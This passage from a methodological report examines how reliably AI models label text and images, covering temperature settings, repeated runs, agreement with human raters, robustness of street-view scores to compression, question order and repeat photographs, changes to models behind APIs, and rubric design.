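Part of the fall could come from the smaller number of runs, because the most common verdict in a small sample tends to look more common than it really is. A judge that tossed a fair coin would have an average flip rate of about 44% over 50 runs and 38% over ten. That effect is much too small to explain a fall from 13.3% to 2.8%. A more serious doubt is about the flips that remained at temperature zero, which Yagubyan attributes to rounding and batching. The protocol also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs. If the shuffling continued at temperature zero, the requests weren't identical, and the change in order may have caused some of the flips.

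The flips came mostly from a minority of questions. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of zero on eight questions and above 20% on another eight. When Yagubyan split the questions by their average flip rate across the two models, 14 had a mean of 2.9% and the other 15 had a mean of 23.6%. The softmax formula predicts this pattern if some pairs are nearly tied and others are not. Image labels probably behave the same way, with stable scores for clear cases and unstable ones near the boundary between two scores.

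Graded scores vary less dramatically. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to rate how far written replies flatter the user, from −10 (extreme rejection) to +10 (extreme flattery). They scored 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of the five scores averaged 0.07 points at temperature zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The typical reply varied less than these averages. At 0.5, at least half of the replies received the same score all five times, so a few unstable ones accounted for the average.

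The ranking of the replies hardly changed. The rank correlation between a reply's average score and the level of flattery the researchers had requested when generating it was 0.88, 0.89 and 0.88 at the three temperatures. This is reassuring only for coarse distinctions, because the 30 replies came from three widely separated levels, ten from each, so the test couldn't show whether randomness reorders replies that are close together. The test also used the mean of five scores at each temperature, which removed much of the noise.

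In Tan's street-view study, the scores from repeated requests at temperature zero differed by an average of only 0.01 points. Together these results support a modest version of the first assumption, that setting the temperature to zero makes most labels repeat, with the exceptions concentrated in borderline cases.

### Same label, reliable label

How often a model repeats a label is a poor guide to whether the label matches human judgment. The clearest evidence again comes from text, in Frohn's *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026). At the education organisation Khan Academy, Frohn had models from OpenAI and Google score 900 written conversations in which high-school students explained their answers to mathematics problems. For each conversation, a model decided whether the student met each of two or three criteria, which made 2,100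 decisions in all. Three trained people made the same decisions, and their majority verdict counted as correct.

The models repeated themselves almost perfectly even at temperature 1. Across three, five or seven runs, a version of kappa for more than two raters (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from 0.89 to 0.97. Their Cohen's kappa with the human verdict was much lower, between 0.56 and 0.76 for single runs at temperatures 0 and 1. The two models that repeated themselves most also agreed least with people at this temperature:

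| Model, at temperature 1 | Kappa between its own runs (seven runs) | Kappa with people (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.97 | 0.71 |

Setting the temperature to zero didn't improve agreement with people. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a single run did about as well at zero as at 1. For the two smaller models, agreement was lower at zero, falling from 0.76 to 0.67 for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 0.75 to 0.56 for GPT-5.4 Nano. Across all four models, the odds of a correct decision were about 21% higher at temperature 1.

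The drop for GPT-5.4 Nano is puzzling because its runs at temperature 1 agreed closely with one another, so one would expect the label at temperature zero to match the usual one. Frohn doesn't identify the cause. One possible cause is the effect in the new-cars example. The model's answers averaged about 50 tokens, so they contained more than the decision itself, and the most probable opening could have regularly led to a decision that was rare among random draws. Whatever the cause, the result shows that temperature zero can make labels worse, so it isn't a safe default.

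Jung, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment*, found the same gap between repetition and agreement when the labels were graded scores. They used transcripts of 21 German medical students, each interviewing four fictional patients. Two people with medical expertise rated the students' reasoning on eight items, each from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini rated the same transcripts at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7, with an ordinary prompt and with one that told the model to act as an expert. The study ran each of the eight combinations twice.

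The ICC between the two rounds was between 0.76 and 0.87 for most combinations, but GPT-4o-mini was less consistent at the higher temperature with the expert prompt. GPT-4o-mini's ICC with the human raters was below 0.20 throughout, while GPT-4o's was between 0.41 and 0.57. The two human raters had an ICC of 0.45 with each other. These figures are rough because there were only 21 students, but the difference between the models is large, and it could not have been found from the repeat runs alone.

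Raising the temperature also raised the average score from the smaller model, GPT-4o-mini. With the ordinary prompt, it averaged 3.52 at a temperature of 0.2, compared with 3.19 for the human raters. Raising the temperature to 0.7 added another 0.26 points. GPT-4o's average hardly changed. Researchers who raise the temperature to see how much the labels vary may therefore also shift the average, so they have to check it against human scores again.

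### Reliable label, valid label

Repeated runs, or different models, can agree closely because they misread the rubric in the same way. In the study by Jung and colleagues, one item asked whether a student's questions pointed to specific causes of the patient's symptoms. The models agreed with one another but not with the human raters. The researchers suggest that the models and the people understood "suggesting specific causes" differently. Changing the temperature does not fix this kind of error, because the runs agree on the wrong interpretation.

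The main test of temperature on images concerns emotional reactions. In *Can ChatGPT rate body-related images like humans?*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-chat-latest rate 80 established pictures of male and female bodies, some idealised and some not, at four temperature settings. The models rated how pleasant each picture is (valence) and how strong a reaction it provokes (arousal), which psychologists need to know before they use such pictures to study body dissatisfaction. The researchers compared these ratings with existing human ones using intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs), Pearson correlations and measures of error.

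No temperature was consistently better, but at every setting both models' ratings matched human ratings more closely for valence than for arousal. A user who needs good arousal scores can't get them by changing the temperature. The models also showed biases that differed between pictures of men and pictures of women, and these biases would persist even if the models gave the same labels on every run.

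Labels for an attribute that the picture doesn't show, such as a street's household income, can match people's labels perfectly and still be wrong. Only a comparison with income records would show whether the income labels are right.

### Which models still accept a temperature

Many of the newest models no longer let users choose the temperature. These are reasoning models, which write a long internal text before answering, and their providers control the sampling of that text. Users instead set a reasoning effort, which governs its length.

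OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from requests unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so their users can't set the temperature to request deterministic decoding. GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI recommends for visual reasoning such as matching product photographs to a catalogue, does offer it, as do GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The same rule covers token probabilities, so users of GPT-6 Astra also can't get the numbers needed for a probability-weighted score.

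The restriction began with earlier models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer reports that gpt-5-nano rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepted only the default of 1. Another developer found by trial that gpt-5-chat-latest still accepted a temperature but did not return probabilities. Xiao and colleagues used gpt-5-chat-latest as one of two models to test temperature on body images.

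Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the temperature, as well as top_p and top_k, two settings that limit the candidates the software may draw. Reasoning is always on in these models. Anthropic's documentation for the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 warns that any temperature other than the default produces an error. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), setting a temperature can also produce an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for high-volume work. The notes imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts other values, since they describe what happens to requests that use them.

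Google has been more permissive. Frohn ran Gemini 3 Flash Preview at temperatures of 0 and 1, but reports that Google advises against changing the temperature of its Gemini 3 models.

| Models | Temperature | Reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available | "Low" or higher |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Available only at effort "none" | "None" or higher |
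| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Omit | Always on, five levels |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Can produce an error | On by default, adjustable effort |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Default value only | Adjustable |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Apparently available | Adjustable |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Available, but Google advises against changes | "Minimal" or higher |

Researchers can still fix the reasoning effort, which is worth setting explicitly because the defaults differ. Claude Opus 5.5 uses "medium" and Claude Fable 5.2 uses "high", so a researcher who changes only the model's name also changes the effort. Effort can noticeably affect the labels. In Frohn's text experiment, Gemini 3 Flash Preview's kappa with people rose from 0.71 at "minimal" to 0.78 at "medium". GPT-5.4's rose from 0.70 with no reasoning to 0.76 at "low" and then stayed level. The two smaller OpenAI models did worse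 at "low" than with no reasoning. More effort doesn't reliably improve labels, so researchers have to try several levels on images with human scores.

Setting the reasoning effort doesn't make a label deterministic either, because the model can still write different reasoning on each run. A higher level doesn't always produce more reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 716 reasoning tokens per request at "medium" and 417 at "high".

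The model version should also stay the same for the whole job. Providers offer snapshots, which are versions meant not to change. OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one snapshot, which has the same name as the model and no date, so a researcher should record when the requests were sent. Providers also withdraw snapshots. Anthropic gave two months' notice that it would retire the September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. Nobody can rerun a labelling job through a service that has withdrawn the model, but a researcher who keeps a copy of a model with public weights can still use it.

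### One label, several draws or a weighted score

When the provider allows a choice, a researcher can take one deterministic label, average several random draws, or weight the possible scores by their probabilities. For the drawing with probabilities of 0.10, 0.46 and 0.44, the deterministic label is 4 and the weighted score is 4.34. Single draws at temperature 1 have a standard deviation of 0.65, so the mean of ten independent draws has a standard error of 0.65/√10, or about 0.21. That mean will usually fall between 4.1 and 4.6.

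The deterministic label needs only one request and is easy to audit, but it doesn't show the near-tie. It is always 0.34 points from the model's average score, and the mean of four draws is typically about as close (0.65/√4 = 0.33). Repeating the request at temperature zero doesn't show the near-tie either, because ten runs will probably return ten 4s. Yagubyan recommends at least ten runs at temperature zero as a minimum standard, but these runs mostly measure the rounding effects described above.

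This also affects averages over many images. Suppose 1,000 drawings all have the same three probabilities. Deterministic decoding gives an average of 4.00, while one random draw per drawing gives an average of 4.34 with a standard error of 0.02, for the same number of requests. In a mixed collection, deterministic decoding rounds some labels up and others down, so the errors partly cancel. They cancel less for rare attributes. If a model puts the probability of a crack at 30% for each of 100 building photographs, deterministic decoding labels none as cracked and random draws label about 30 as cracked. The second count is better if the probabilities are accurate, which a researcher would have to check against inspections.

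A weighted score gives the same average as a very large number of draws from one request, without the noise. It works well when the labeller returns only a number, as in the test on rock photographs by Dickson and colleagues. It works less well after written reasoning. In the street example, the score is mostly determined once the model has written its remark, so the weighted score from one run is about 7 or about 5, while the average over many runs is 5.8. Only repeated runs include the variation in the reasoning, and they are the only way to see any variation when a model's probabilities are unavailable.

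For categories such as "graffiti" and "no graffiti", researchers usually take a majority vote over repeated runs. Close cases need more runs than clear ones. In Yagubyan's text comparisons, one run at temperature 1 matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. On average, reaching 90% agreement took three runs and reaching 95% took 11. On the unstable half of the questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and 50 were not enough for 95%. For close cases, the share of runs giving each label is more informative than the majority label alone. A person should probably check a photograph that gets "graffiti" in 26 of 50 runs.

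These figures measure agreement with the model's own usual verdict, and agreement with people may not improve at all. In Frohn's test, going from one vote to seven raised kappa with the human verdict by at most 0.02 for any model, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Frohn also cites Xue and colleagues, who found a gain of less than 1% from five votes when models scored short written answers. The runs were so alike that the majority verdict nearly always matched that of a single run, and voting cannot remove errors that appear in every run.

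Averaging helps more when single scores are noisy. Yagubyan also had the models score each answer separately from 1 to 10, 50 times at temperature 1. The ICC between runs was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. These values are low partly because nearly all the answers were good, with averages above 9, so there was little real variation between them. Putting 0.58 into the Spearman–Brown formula from the previous section gives a reliability of 0.87 for the mean of five runs and 0.93 for the mean of ten. These reliabilities describe how well one batch of runs predicts another from the same model.

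Money for extra runs could also go to a different model or to human ratings. At Frohn's prices, from March 2026, seven runs of GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning cost $1.89 per 1,000 decisions and reached a kappa of 0.76 with people. One run of Gemini 3 Flash Preview at "high" effort cost $1.91 and reached 0.77. The difference is small, and prices for images will differ, but the comparison is worth making before paying for repeats. A cheap way to start is to label perhaps 50 images five times each, on different days so that server load varies. If the scores barely move, one run per image is enough, and the rest of the budget can go to human ratings.

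## Whether the score survives a change that should not matter

Sending an identical request twice tests whether the model gives the same answer, but in practice a labeller seldom gets the same input twice. A website may recompress a photograph on upload, a researcher may move a question within the prompt, or a camera car may return to a street on a cloudy day. None of these changes affects how wealthy the street is, so a reliable wealth score should stay roughly the same.

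### One street, photographed again

The fullest test is Tan's street-view study, in which gemini-2.5-flash scored photographs on twelve attributes. The photographs came from CityPulse, a public collection of Google Street View images taken between 2007 and 2023 in Boston, Seattle, San Francisco, Oakland and Los Angeles. Annotators had marked any substantial redevelopment at each location. They marked none at 435 locations, which gave Tan 4,648 pairs of photographs of an unchanged street, taken in the same direction on successive visits.

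In 2017, builders put eight townhouses on a vacant lot in Oakland, and the model's scores for wealth and upkeep at that location rose and stayed high. Nobody built or removed anything there between the photographs taken in June 2021 and January 2023, but in the second the trees had lost their leaves and the sky was overcast. When given both photographs and asked about physical change, the model reported none, but its scores for the two still differed by 1.08 points on average across the twelve attributes.

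To judge the size of such differences, Tan compares them with the differences between streets:

R = (mean difference between two visits to the same unchanged street) / (mean difference between two streets in the same city)

The result is 0.80 / 1.19, or 67%. At 0%, a second visit would not change the score, and at 100% it would change the score as much as moving to another street. R was between 41% and 89% for eleven attributes and 111% for "lively". The denominator uses each street's average over all its photographs because a map of a city is meant to show lasting differences. Two single photographs of different streets differ by 1.57 points, so using single photographs in the denominator would give about 51%.

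Other tests changed less than a second visit does, and some changed nothing at all:

| What differs between the two scores | Mean difference (points) | Share of the difference between streets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, same batch of requests | 0.01 | 1% |
| Nothing, a later batch | 0.24 | 20% |
| Nothing, but one score from each batch | 0.58 | 49% |
| JPEG compression (quality 88 or 92) | 0.52 | 43% |
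| Order of the twelve questions | 0.53 | 45% |
| A second photograph of the unchanged street | 0.80 | 67% |
| A different street in the same city | 1.19 | 100% |

JPEG discards fine detail to save space, and people can't see the difference between quality 88 and quality 92. The model's scores still moved by half a point between the two. Identical requests in the same batch gave almost identical answers, so a repeat test with the same file would have made this labeller look nearly perfect. Setting the temperature to zero made the answer repeatable for one exact input, but did not keep it the same when the input changed trivially.

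The scores still carry information about streets. For each attribute, Tan computed the intraclass correlation of the scores each view received across visits. The average across attributes was 0.58, with 0.80 for greenery, 0.68 for "beautiful", 0.67 for "wealthy", 0.57 for "safe", 0.47 for "lively" and 0.40 for pavement condition. The attributes with high values depend on buildings and plants. Tan suggests that those with low values depend on what happens to be in the frame, such as people, traffic or a wet road. Visits to a typical location spanned 11 years, so scores from visits closer together are probably somewhat more reliable.

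A value of 0.58 is moderate for measuring the level of a street's score and poor for measuring a change in it. Suppose the scores in a city have a variance of 1, of which 0.58 comes from differences between streets and 0.42 from differences between visits to the same street. Subtracting one visit's score from another's cancels the street's part and adds the variances of the two visits' parts, so the difference has a variance of 0.84 even if nothing on the street changed. A real change has to be detected against that variation.

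### How much averaging removes

Part of the 0.80 points comes from the scoring and part from the photographs. The four question orders that Tan tried on photographs from 200 unchanged locations make it possible to separate the two. If the scoring noise is independent between orders, the variance of the difference between two photographs follows a simple rule:

variance = photograph part + scoring part / number of orders

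The variance was 1.46 with one order and 0.90 with the average of four. Averaging four orders removes three-quarters of the variance due to scoring, so the drop of 0.56 means that part is 0.75. The remaining 0.71 is due to the photographs, so each part accounts for about half of the original variance. Averaging twelve orders would reduce the variance to 0.77, and no number of orders would reduce it below 0.71.

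Compression and question order seem to trigger the same instability. If they acted separately, changing both would move a score by 0.76 points, but the observed change was 0.60, about the same as from changing the order alone. Averaging over question orders therefore also removes the effect of compression. Using one fixed order doesn't help, because an order that raises one photograph's score may lower another's.

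The half that stays with the photograph would be harmless if a researcher could predict and subtract it. Tan tried to predict it using six measurements of each image that respond to haze, contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and glare. A statistical model using these, the season and the time between visits did worse than guessing the average on ten of the twelve attributes. Its best result was on greenery, where it explained 7.5% of the variance. The six measurements describe the whole image, so they miss a parked lorry or a group of people on the pavement. Comparing photographs from the same season reduced the difference by only 0.03 points, although season matters a lot for greenery in Boston and Seattle, where the score differed by 1.51 points between a photograph with leaves and one without, and by 0.87 between two photographs in the same leaf state.

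Some of the 0.80 points may come from real change, since the annotators recorded only substantial redevelopment and not smaller changes such as a new sign or a coat of paint. But real change can't account for a large part of it, because photographs taken less than a year apart differed by 0.75 points, and those taken four to eight years apart differed by 0.91.

Averaging the scores of two photographs facing opposite directions at each location cut the difference from 0.80 to 0.64 points, with one extra request per visit. Averaging over four question orders reduced it by about as much but took three extra requests.

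### Bad weather and other cameras

Tan's digitally degraded photographs imitated fog, rain and fourteen other conditions at several strengths, and the models scored the streets in them as worse-looking. The shifts were small. Fog of realistic density made Qwen2.5-VL-72B rate streets as more boring by 0.38 of the standard deviation between photographs, the largest shift on any attribute. No alteration of realistic strength moved the model's average score more than changing the order of the questions did.

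Averaging doesn't remove these shifts because they run in one direction. Correcting for them requires a separate estimate for each labeller. Gemini-3.7-flash shifted detectably on eleven of the twelve attributes, Qwen2.5-VL-72B on four and Llama 4 Maverick on three.

A change of camera causes more errors when the task is to detect change. Volunteers who upload street photographs to sites such as Mapillary use anything from old dashcams to wide-angle action cameras. Tan took 40 Mapillary panoramas of San Francisco and cut two ordinary pictures out of each, one with the narrow view of a 2015 dashcam and the other with the wide view of a 2024 action camera turned by four degrees. Nothing in the scene could have changed between the two pictures, but Gemini-2.5-flash reported a physical change in 23 of the 40 scenes, most often in street furniture or façades.

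Recomputing both pictures as if one camera had taken them, with a field of view that both could cover, reduced false reports to 2 of 40. It also reduced the difference in attribute scores from 0.53 to 0.34 points, close to the 0.31 points that invisible re-compression causes. With only 40 scenes, the true rate of false reports after correction could still be as high as one in six, but the improvement is far too large to be chance.

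The prompt also affects how much change the model reports. On 172 pairs of Street View photographs from four locations, gemini-2.5-flash reported change in 98% of pairs when the prompt only described the task. Telling it to ignore weather, traffic and similar differences lowered this to 86%, and asking only for substantial change lowered it to 77%. The annotators had marked redevelopment in 14%. Some of the gap arises because the model reported real changes that the annotators did not count as redevelopment. Three of the pairs counted as errors showed a new construction fence, fresh graffiti with a new stop sign, and a repainted kerb.

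### What the scores can support

A map of score changes on single streets is misleading, because a change in score is weak evidence about any one street. Tan ranked all changes between visits by how far they moved in the direction typical of redevelopment. One in five of the top tenth involved redevelopment, compared with one in twelve overall, and three-quarters of the redevelopments were outside the top tenth.

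Averages over groups are more useful. Across 224 visits before and after redevelopment, the greenery score fell by 0.35 points relative to unchanged streets, while building condition rose by 0.24 and enclosure by 0.19, alongside the 0.20 rise in "wealthy". These figures are adjusted for differences between the cities. Detecting a change of 0.3 points in a district takes about 60 locations, and 0.2 points about 140, if the researcher compares them with unchanged streets photographed in the same months.

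When Tan compared images strictly within the same months, which was possible for 92 of the redeveloped cases, the effects on greenery and building condition kept their size. The effect on "wealthy" fell to 0.16 points and the effect on enclosure to 0.07, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The sample was small, so this doesn't refute the larger estimate, but the claim that redevelopment makes streets look wealthier is less secure than the claim that it removes greenery.

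The main limit of the study is that one model, gemini-2.5-flash, scored the whole Street View collection. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is also sensitive to trivial changes. Its scores moved by 0.49 points when the questions changed order, though by only 0.24 when the file was re-compressed. Nobody has measured how far its scores differ between two visits to the same street, so the 67% describes one labeller and one prompt in five American cities. The argument for testing a labeller on second photographs still applies more widely.

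### Other attributes and other changes

Results for other kinds of label are mixed, partly because a coarse label can hide small changes. In *Leveraging Multimodal LLMs for Built Environment and Housing Attribute Assessment*, three models labelled 143 street-view images on twelve categorical attributes, such as walkability and architectural era. Each model labelled every image five times, with the attributes in a new random order each time. Pairs of runs gave the same label 94% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 86% for GPT-5.4. The study had no runs with a fixed order, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs. Again, the most stable model was not the one that agreed most closely with people. On 25 images that six architecture experts had also labelled, Gemini's labels correlated with the experts' at 0.84, compared with 0.80 for Claude.

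Labels with only two values can be stable under changes to the image. Baia, Xompero and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification*, had open models classify 1,796 photographs as private or public. Heavy JPEG compression and large changes in brightness barely affected LLaVA's accuracy, and the labels that did change mostly went from public to private. Despite this stability, LLaVA was less accurate than a much smaller program trained specifically on private and public photographs.

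LLaVA caught far fewer private photographs when Baia and colleagues replaced a short question about private information with the longer instructions once given to human annotators. The share it caught fell from 89% to 52% on one collection and from 70% to 10% on another. The longer prompt also changes the question, because it defines a private photograph as one to share only with trusted people, rather than one that contains private information.

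Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Ask Me Again Differently*, compared wordings that were closer in meaning, such as "Is the person in the image [trait]?" and "Can this person be described as [trait]?" They asked five small open models about 100 personality traits of people in 5,010 face photographs. The probability of a "yes" differed significantly between wordings. With so many photographs, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant, so the result shows that wording matters but gives little indication of how much. Faces also give no evidence of traits such as loyalty, and answers without any support in the image may be especially easy to change.

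Fine spatial judgments appear more fragile than general ones. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) asked nine models which of two marked points in an image was closer to the camera. Changing the JPEG quality, at levels where people hardly notice, reordered the models' ranking on this task but produced only one swap on a set of general questions about images. However, five of the models were within 2.4 percentage points of one another, so one or two changed answers could swap them. Changing the markers had a clearer effect. Replacing the red circles with squares lowered InternVL3-8B's accuracy from 76% to 64%. Researchers who draw a dot or a box on a photograph to show which building the labeller should rate should therefore try more than one style.

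### The same name, a different labeller

Tan's two batches, run two months apart, differed by 0.58 points even though they used the same photographs, prompt and model name. The second batch added a random seed, but varying the seed within that batch made no difference. On six of the attributes, the scores also moved in one direction by up to 0.32 points, as much as redevelopment changes them. A researcher who scored old photographs in the first batch and new ones in the second could have mistaken this shift for urban renewal.

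Tan had sent the requests through OpenRouter, which passes them on to model providers. OpenRouter can reach gemini-2.5-flash through several of Google's systems, and nobody recorded which one had answered the first batch. The cause could be a change to the model or a different system running the same model. A model name refers to a service that includes the weights, software, hardware, safety filters and any hidden instructions, and the provider can change any of these without changing the name.

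To find out how often this happens, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities always vary slightly, so they flagged a change only when a day's values differed from the previous day's by far more than usual. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the services. All but three affected models with public weights, which many companies host. They found none at OpenAI's 19 services.

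OpenAI's own systems look less steady. Its older interface returns a code with each answer, called the system fingerprint, that identifies the configuration that produced it. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same request 11,600 times to each of six model names over two months. Four of the names were dated and supposed to refer to fixed versions, but each returned between 37 and 163 different codes. No code appeared in more than 19% of the answers from any name.

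These two findings are compatible. A new code may reflect a software update or a different type of chip that hardly changes the probabilities, and the test by Chauvin and colleagues deliberately ignored small shifts. Neither study measured image labels. A test using the letter "x" could not detect, for instance, a change in how a service shrinks photographs before the model processes them, which could alter the scores for small details. A dated name is still better than an undated one, but it doesn't prove that the labeller stayed the same.

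Sometimes the provider replaces the model. On 18 September 2026 Google announced that it would continue to serve its Gemini 2.5 models until further notice, but about six weeks later it withdrew that assurance for gemini-2.5-flash. According to its release notes, as copied in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, requests for that model have gone to gemini-3.5-flash-lite since 1 December. The requests don't fail, so a labelling program that checks only for errors would keep collecting scores, but from a different model. The notes also list the removal of sampling settings, including temperature, among the changes. Since 8 October Google has likewise sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash, which Tan used in the fog and rain experiment, to gemini-3.8-flash. Names ending in "latest" are designed to point to different models over time, and "gemini-flash-latest" changed models twice between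 January and May 2026.

Anyone who repeated Tan's requests today would therefore be testing a different labeller. The stored answers remain, and Tan plans to release them along with the requests that produced them. Tan recommends scoring all the photographs in a comparison in one batch, and recording which service answered as well as the model name.

A job that has to run for months can include the same control photographs in every batch. If single scores differ by 0.58 points on average between batches, the mean change over 50 control photographs has a standard error of roughly 0.12 points. A shift of 0.3 points, the size of a redevelopment effect, would usually be detectable. The researcher could then rescore the earlier photographs before comparing them with the later ones.

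## How the wording and scale of a rubric change the scores

A labeller can return a number when told to "rate how wealthy this street looks, 1 to 10", but the instruction leaves open whether wealth means income or appearance, which features of the street count, how a 6 differs from a 7, and what to do when a lorry fills the frame. Models resolve these points differently, so the score depends partly on the model.

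A detailed rubric can define the attribute, list visible cues, describe what each score means, include exemplars (images with known scores), allow the answer "cannot judge" and fix the output format. The researcher also decides whether each request covers one attribute or several. Researchers test each part by changing it, keeping everything else fixed and scoring the same items again. Most of these experiments use text rather than images, and the effects on scores range from almost none to very large.

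### Defining the attribute

A clear definition may make the rest of the wording matter less. *SCRIBE* (2026) had language models rate defined semantic properties in text, using several versions of the prompt. Rewording the question, changing the rating scale or telling the models to reason first changed the correlation between the models' combined ratings and human ratings by at most 0.015. The researchers had expected this because the definitions specified what each property means. Combining the ratings may have hidden larger changes in individual models.

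The evidence on images is weaker. *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) tested how well multimodal models predict the strength of the emotions that pictures evoke in people. The average correlation with human ratings was 0.82 on a collection that defines the emotions explicitly, and 0.71 and 0.76 on two older collections. But the first collection also has clearer pictures, which an AI system generated to evoke specific emotions, so the definitions may explain only part of the gap.

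A definition can also specify whose impression the score should reflect. Nowicki and colleagues gave two models the age, sex and country of the person whose rating they had to predict. This generally made the predictions worse, and Gemma 3 27B's errors on sadness grew by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Adding the person's mood as well improved predictions for some emotions and worsened them for others. The test covered only two models and one image collection, but it suggests that a phrase such as "as a local resident would see it" may not change the scores in the intended way.

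### Choosing the cues

Cues are the visible features that count as evidence for a score. A researcher can write them from experience or derive them from images that people have already rated. *UrbanAlign* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derived them from Place Pulse 2.0, a collection of over a million comparisons in which people chose which of two street photographs looked, for example, safer or wealthier. The researchers converted the comparisons into a rating for each photograph, picked five photographs with reliably high ratings and five with reliably low ones, and asked GPT-4o to name visible features that separated the two groups.

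For "wealthy", GPT-4o named eight features: the quality of façades, vehicles and lighting, the upkeep of planting and pavements, the state of the infrastructure, how modern the buildings look and how clean the street is. The photograph with the higher façade score was the one people had chosen as wealthier in 71.2% of test pairs, compared with 61.5% for building modernity. Researchers can use such figures to decide which features to keep.

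Scoring by cues did not beat asking GPT-4o directly which street looked wealthier, safer and so on. Averaged over six attributes, GPT-4o agreed with people on 56.7% of pairs when asked directly and on 55.4% when it scored the cues. The comparison slightly favours the direct question because it forced GPT-4o to pick a winner, while the cue method could return a tie, which counted as an error.

Accuracy rose to 72.2% when the researchers weighted each cue using human judgments. For each new pair of photographs, they found the most similar pairs that people had already judged and fitted the weights that best reproduced those ratings. Using a single set of weights for all pairs gave only 61.2%. The gain also depended on scoring the cues in three steps, in which the model described the features, argued for both high and low scores, and then decided. When the model scored the cues in one step,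 accuracy after weighting was 51.9%, lower than without weighting. Each attribute had only 83 to 260 test pairs, so these figures are uncertain by 5 to 10 percentage points.

A list of cues doesn't specify how to combine them. If a rubric names eight cues and asks for one score, the model combines them in an unknown way. Adding up eight separate scores instead makes a parked car count as much as the condition of every building.

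### One overall score or separate criteria

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested whether splitting a broad attribute into separate criteria makes the task easier, using text rather than images. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B graded school essays from three assignments, both overall and on criteria such as organisation and word choice. The researchers compared these grades with human ones using Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two raters put pairs of essays in the same order. It is 1 if they always do and 0 if their orderings are unrelated.

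Scoring criteria separately improved GPT-4o's agreement with people on only one of the three assignments, where the overall rubric combined many complicated judgments. GPT-4o's tau with people on that assignment was 0.44 for the overall grade and slightly higher for four of the five separate criteria. The other two assignments had simpler overall rubrics. GPT-4o's taus there were 0.70 and 0.63 for the overall grade and lower for all but one criterion in each. These comparisons are rough, because people may agree less about a criterion such as language than about an essay as a whole.

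The same study also graded how well language models had followed instructions. When GPT-4o gave an overall score from 1 to 5, its tau with people was 0.54. When the score was instead the share of "yes" answers it gave to a list of yes-or-no questions, tau was 0.46 with a separate request for each question and 0.17 with all the questions in one request, where the model answered "yes" far too often. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the share of "yes" answers also did badly because it counts every question equally, whereas people care more about some requirements than others.

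On the essays, the benefit of separate requests depended on the model. For Llama, they significantly improved agreement with people on 11 of the 13 criteria and significantly reduced it on none. For GPT-4o, they improved it on six and reduced it on four. The criteria may also overlap more for a model than for people. GPT-4o's overall grades and its grades on the criteria ranked the essays similarly, with taus of 0.75 to 0.84, compared with 0.59 to 0.68 for human grades. Some of that difference arises because the people who gave the overall grades were not the ones who graded the criteria.

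These results may not carry over to photographs, but they are a reason to test whether labelling twelve attributes in one request gives different scores from using a separate request for each. Separate requests would also remove the effect of question order that Tan found. They cost more because each one includes the image again. At half a cent each time an image is sent, 10,000 photographs cost about $50 with one request each and $600 with twelve.

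### Checklists

A checklist replaces a graded judgment with yes-or-no items. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a checklist of about ten items for each of 1,038 detailed images to grade descriptions written by multimodal models. The grader was a language model that was given the descriptions but not the images, so this is not a test of image labelling. An average of about four items per image are essential facts, and a description that misses any of them scores zero. Otherwise the score is the share of the remaining items that the description gets right.

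When Wei and colleagues graded with random subsets of the checklist items, the scores varied less between runs with 80% of the items than with 20%, which is largely what averaging would produce. Two different grading models also ranked three describers in the same order, although one graded about 6% lower. The study did not compare the checklist with a graded scale on the same images.

Essential items need an accurate labeller, because one mistake decides the outcome. If a labeller wrongly rejects each of four items 5% of the time, independently, it will reject 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, of the images that meet all four. That error rate is acceptable when a single failure makes an image useless. Under OpenAI's guide to grading generated images, for example, a mock-up of a checkout screen fails if any required component is missing. Rating the wealth of a street is different, because no single feature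 would justify a score of zero.

### The numbers on the scale

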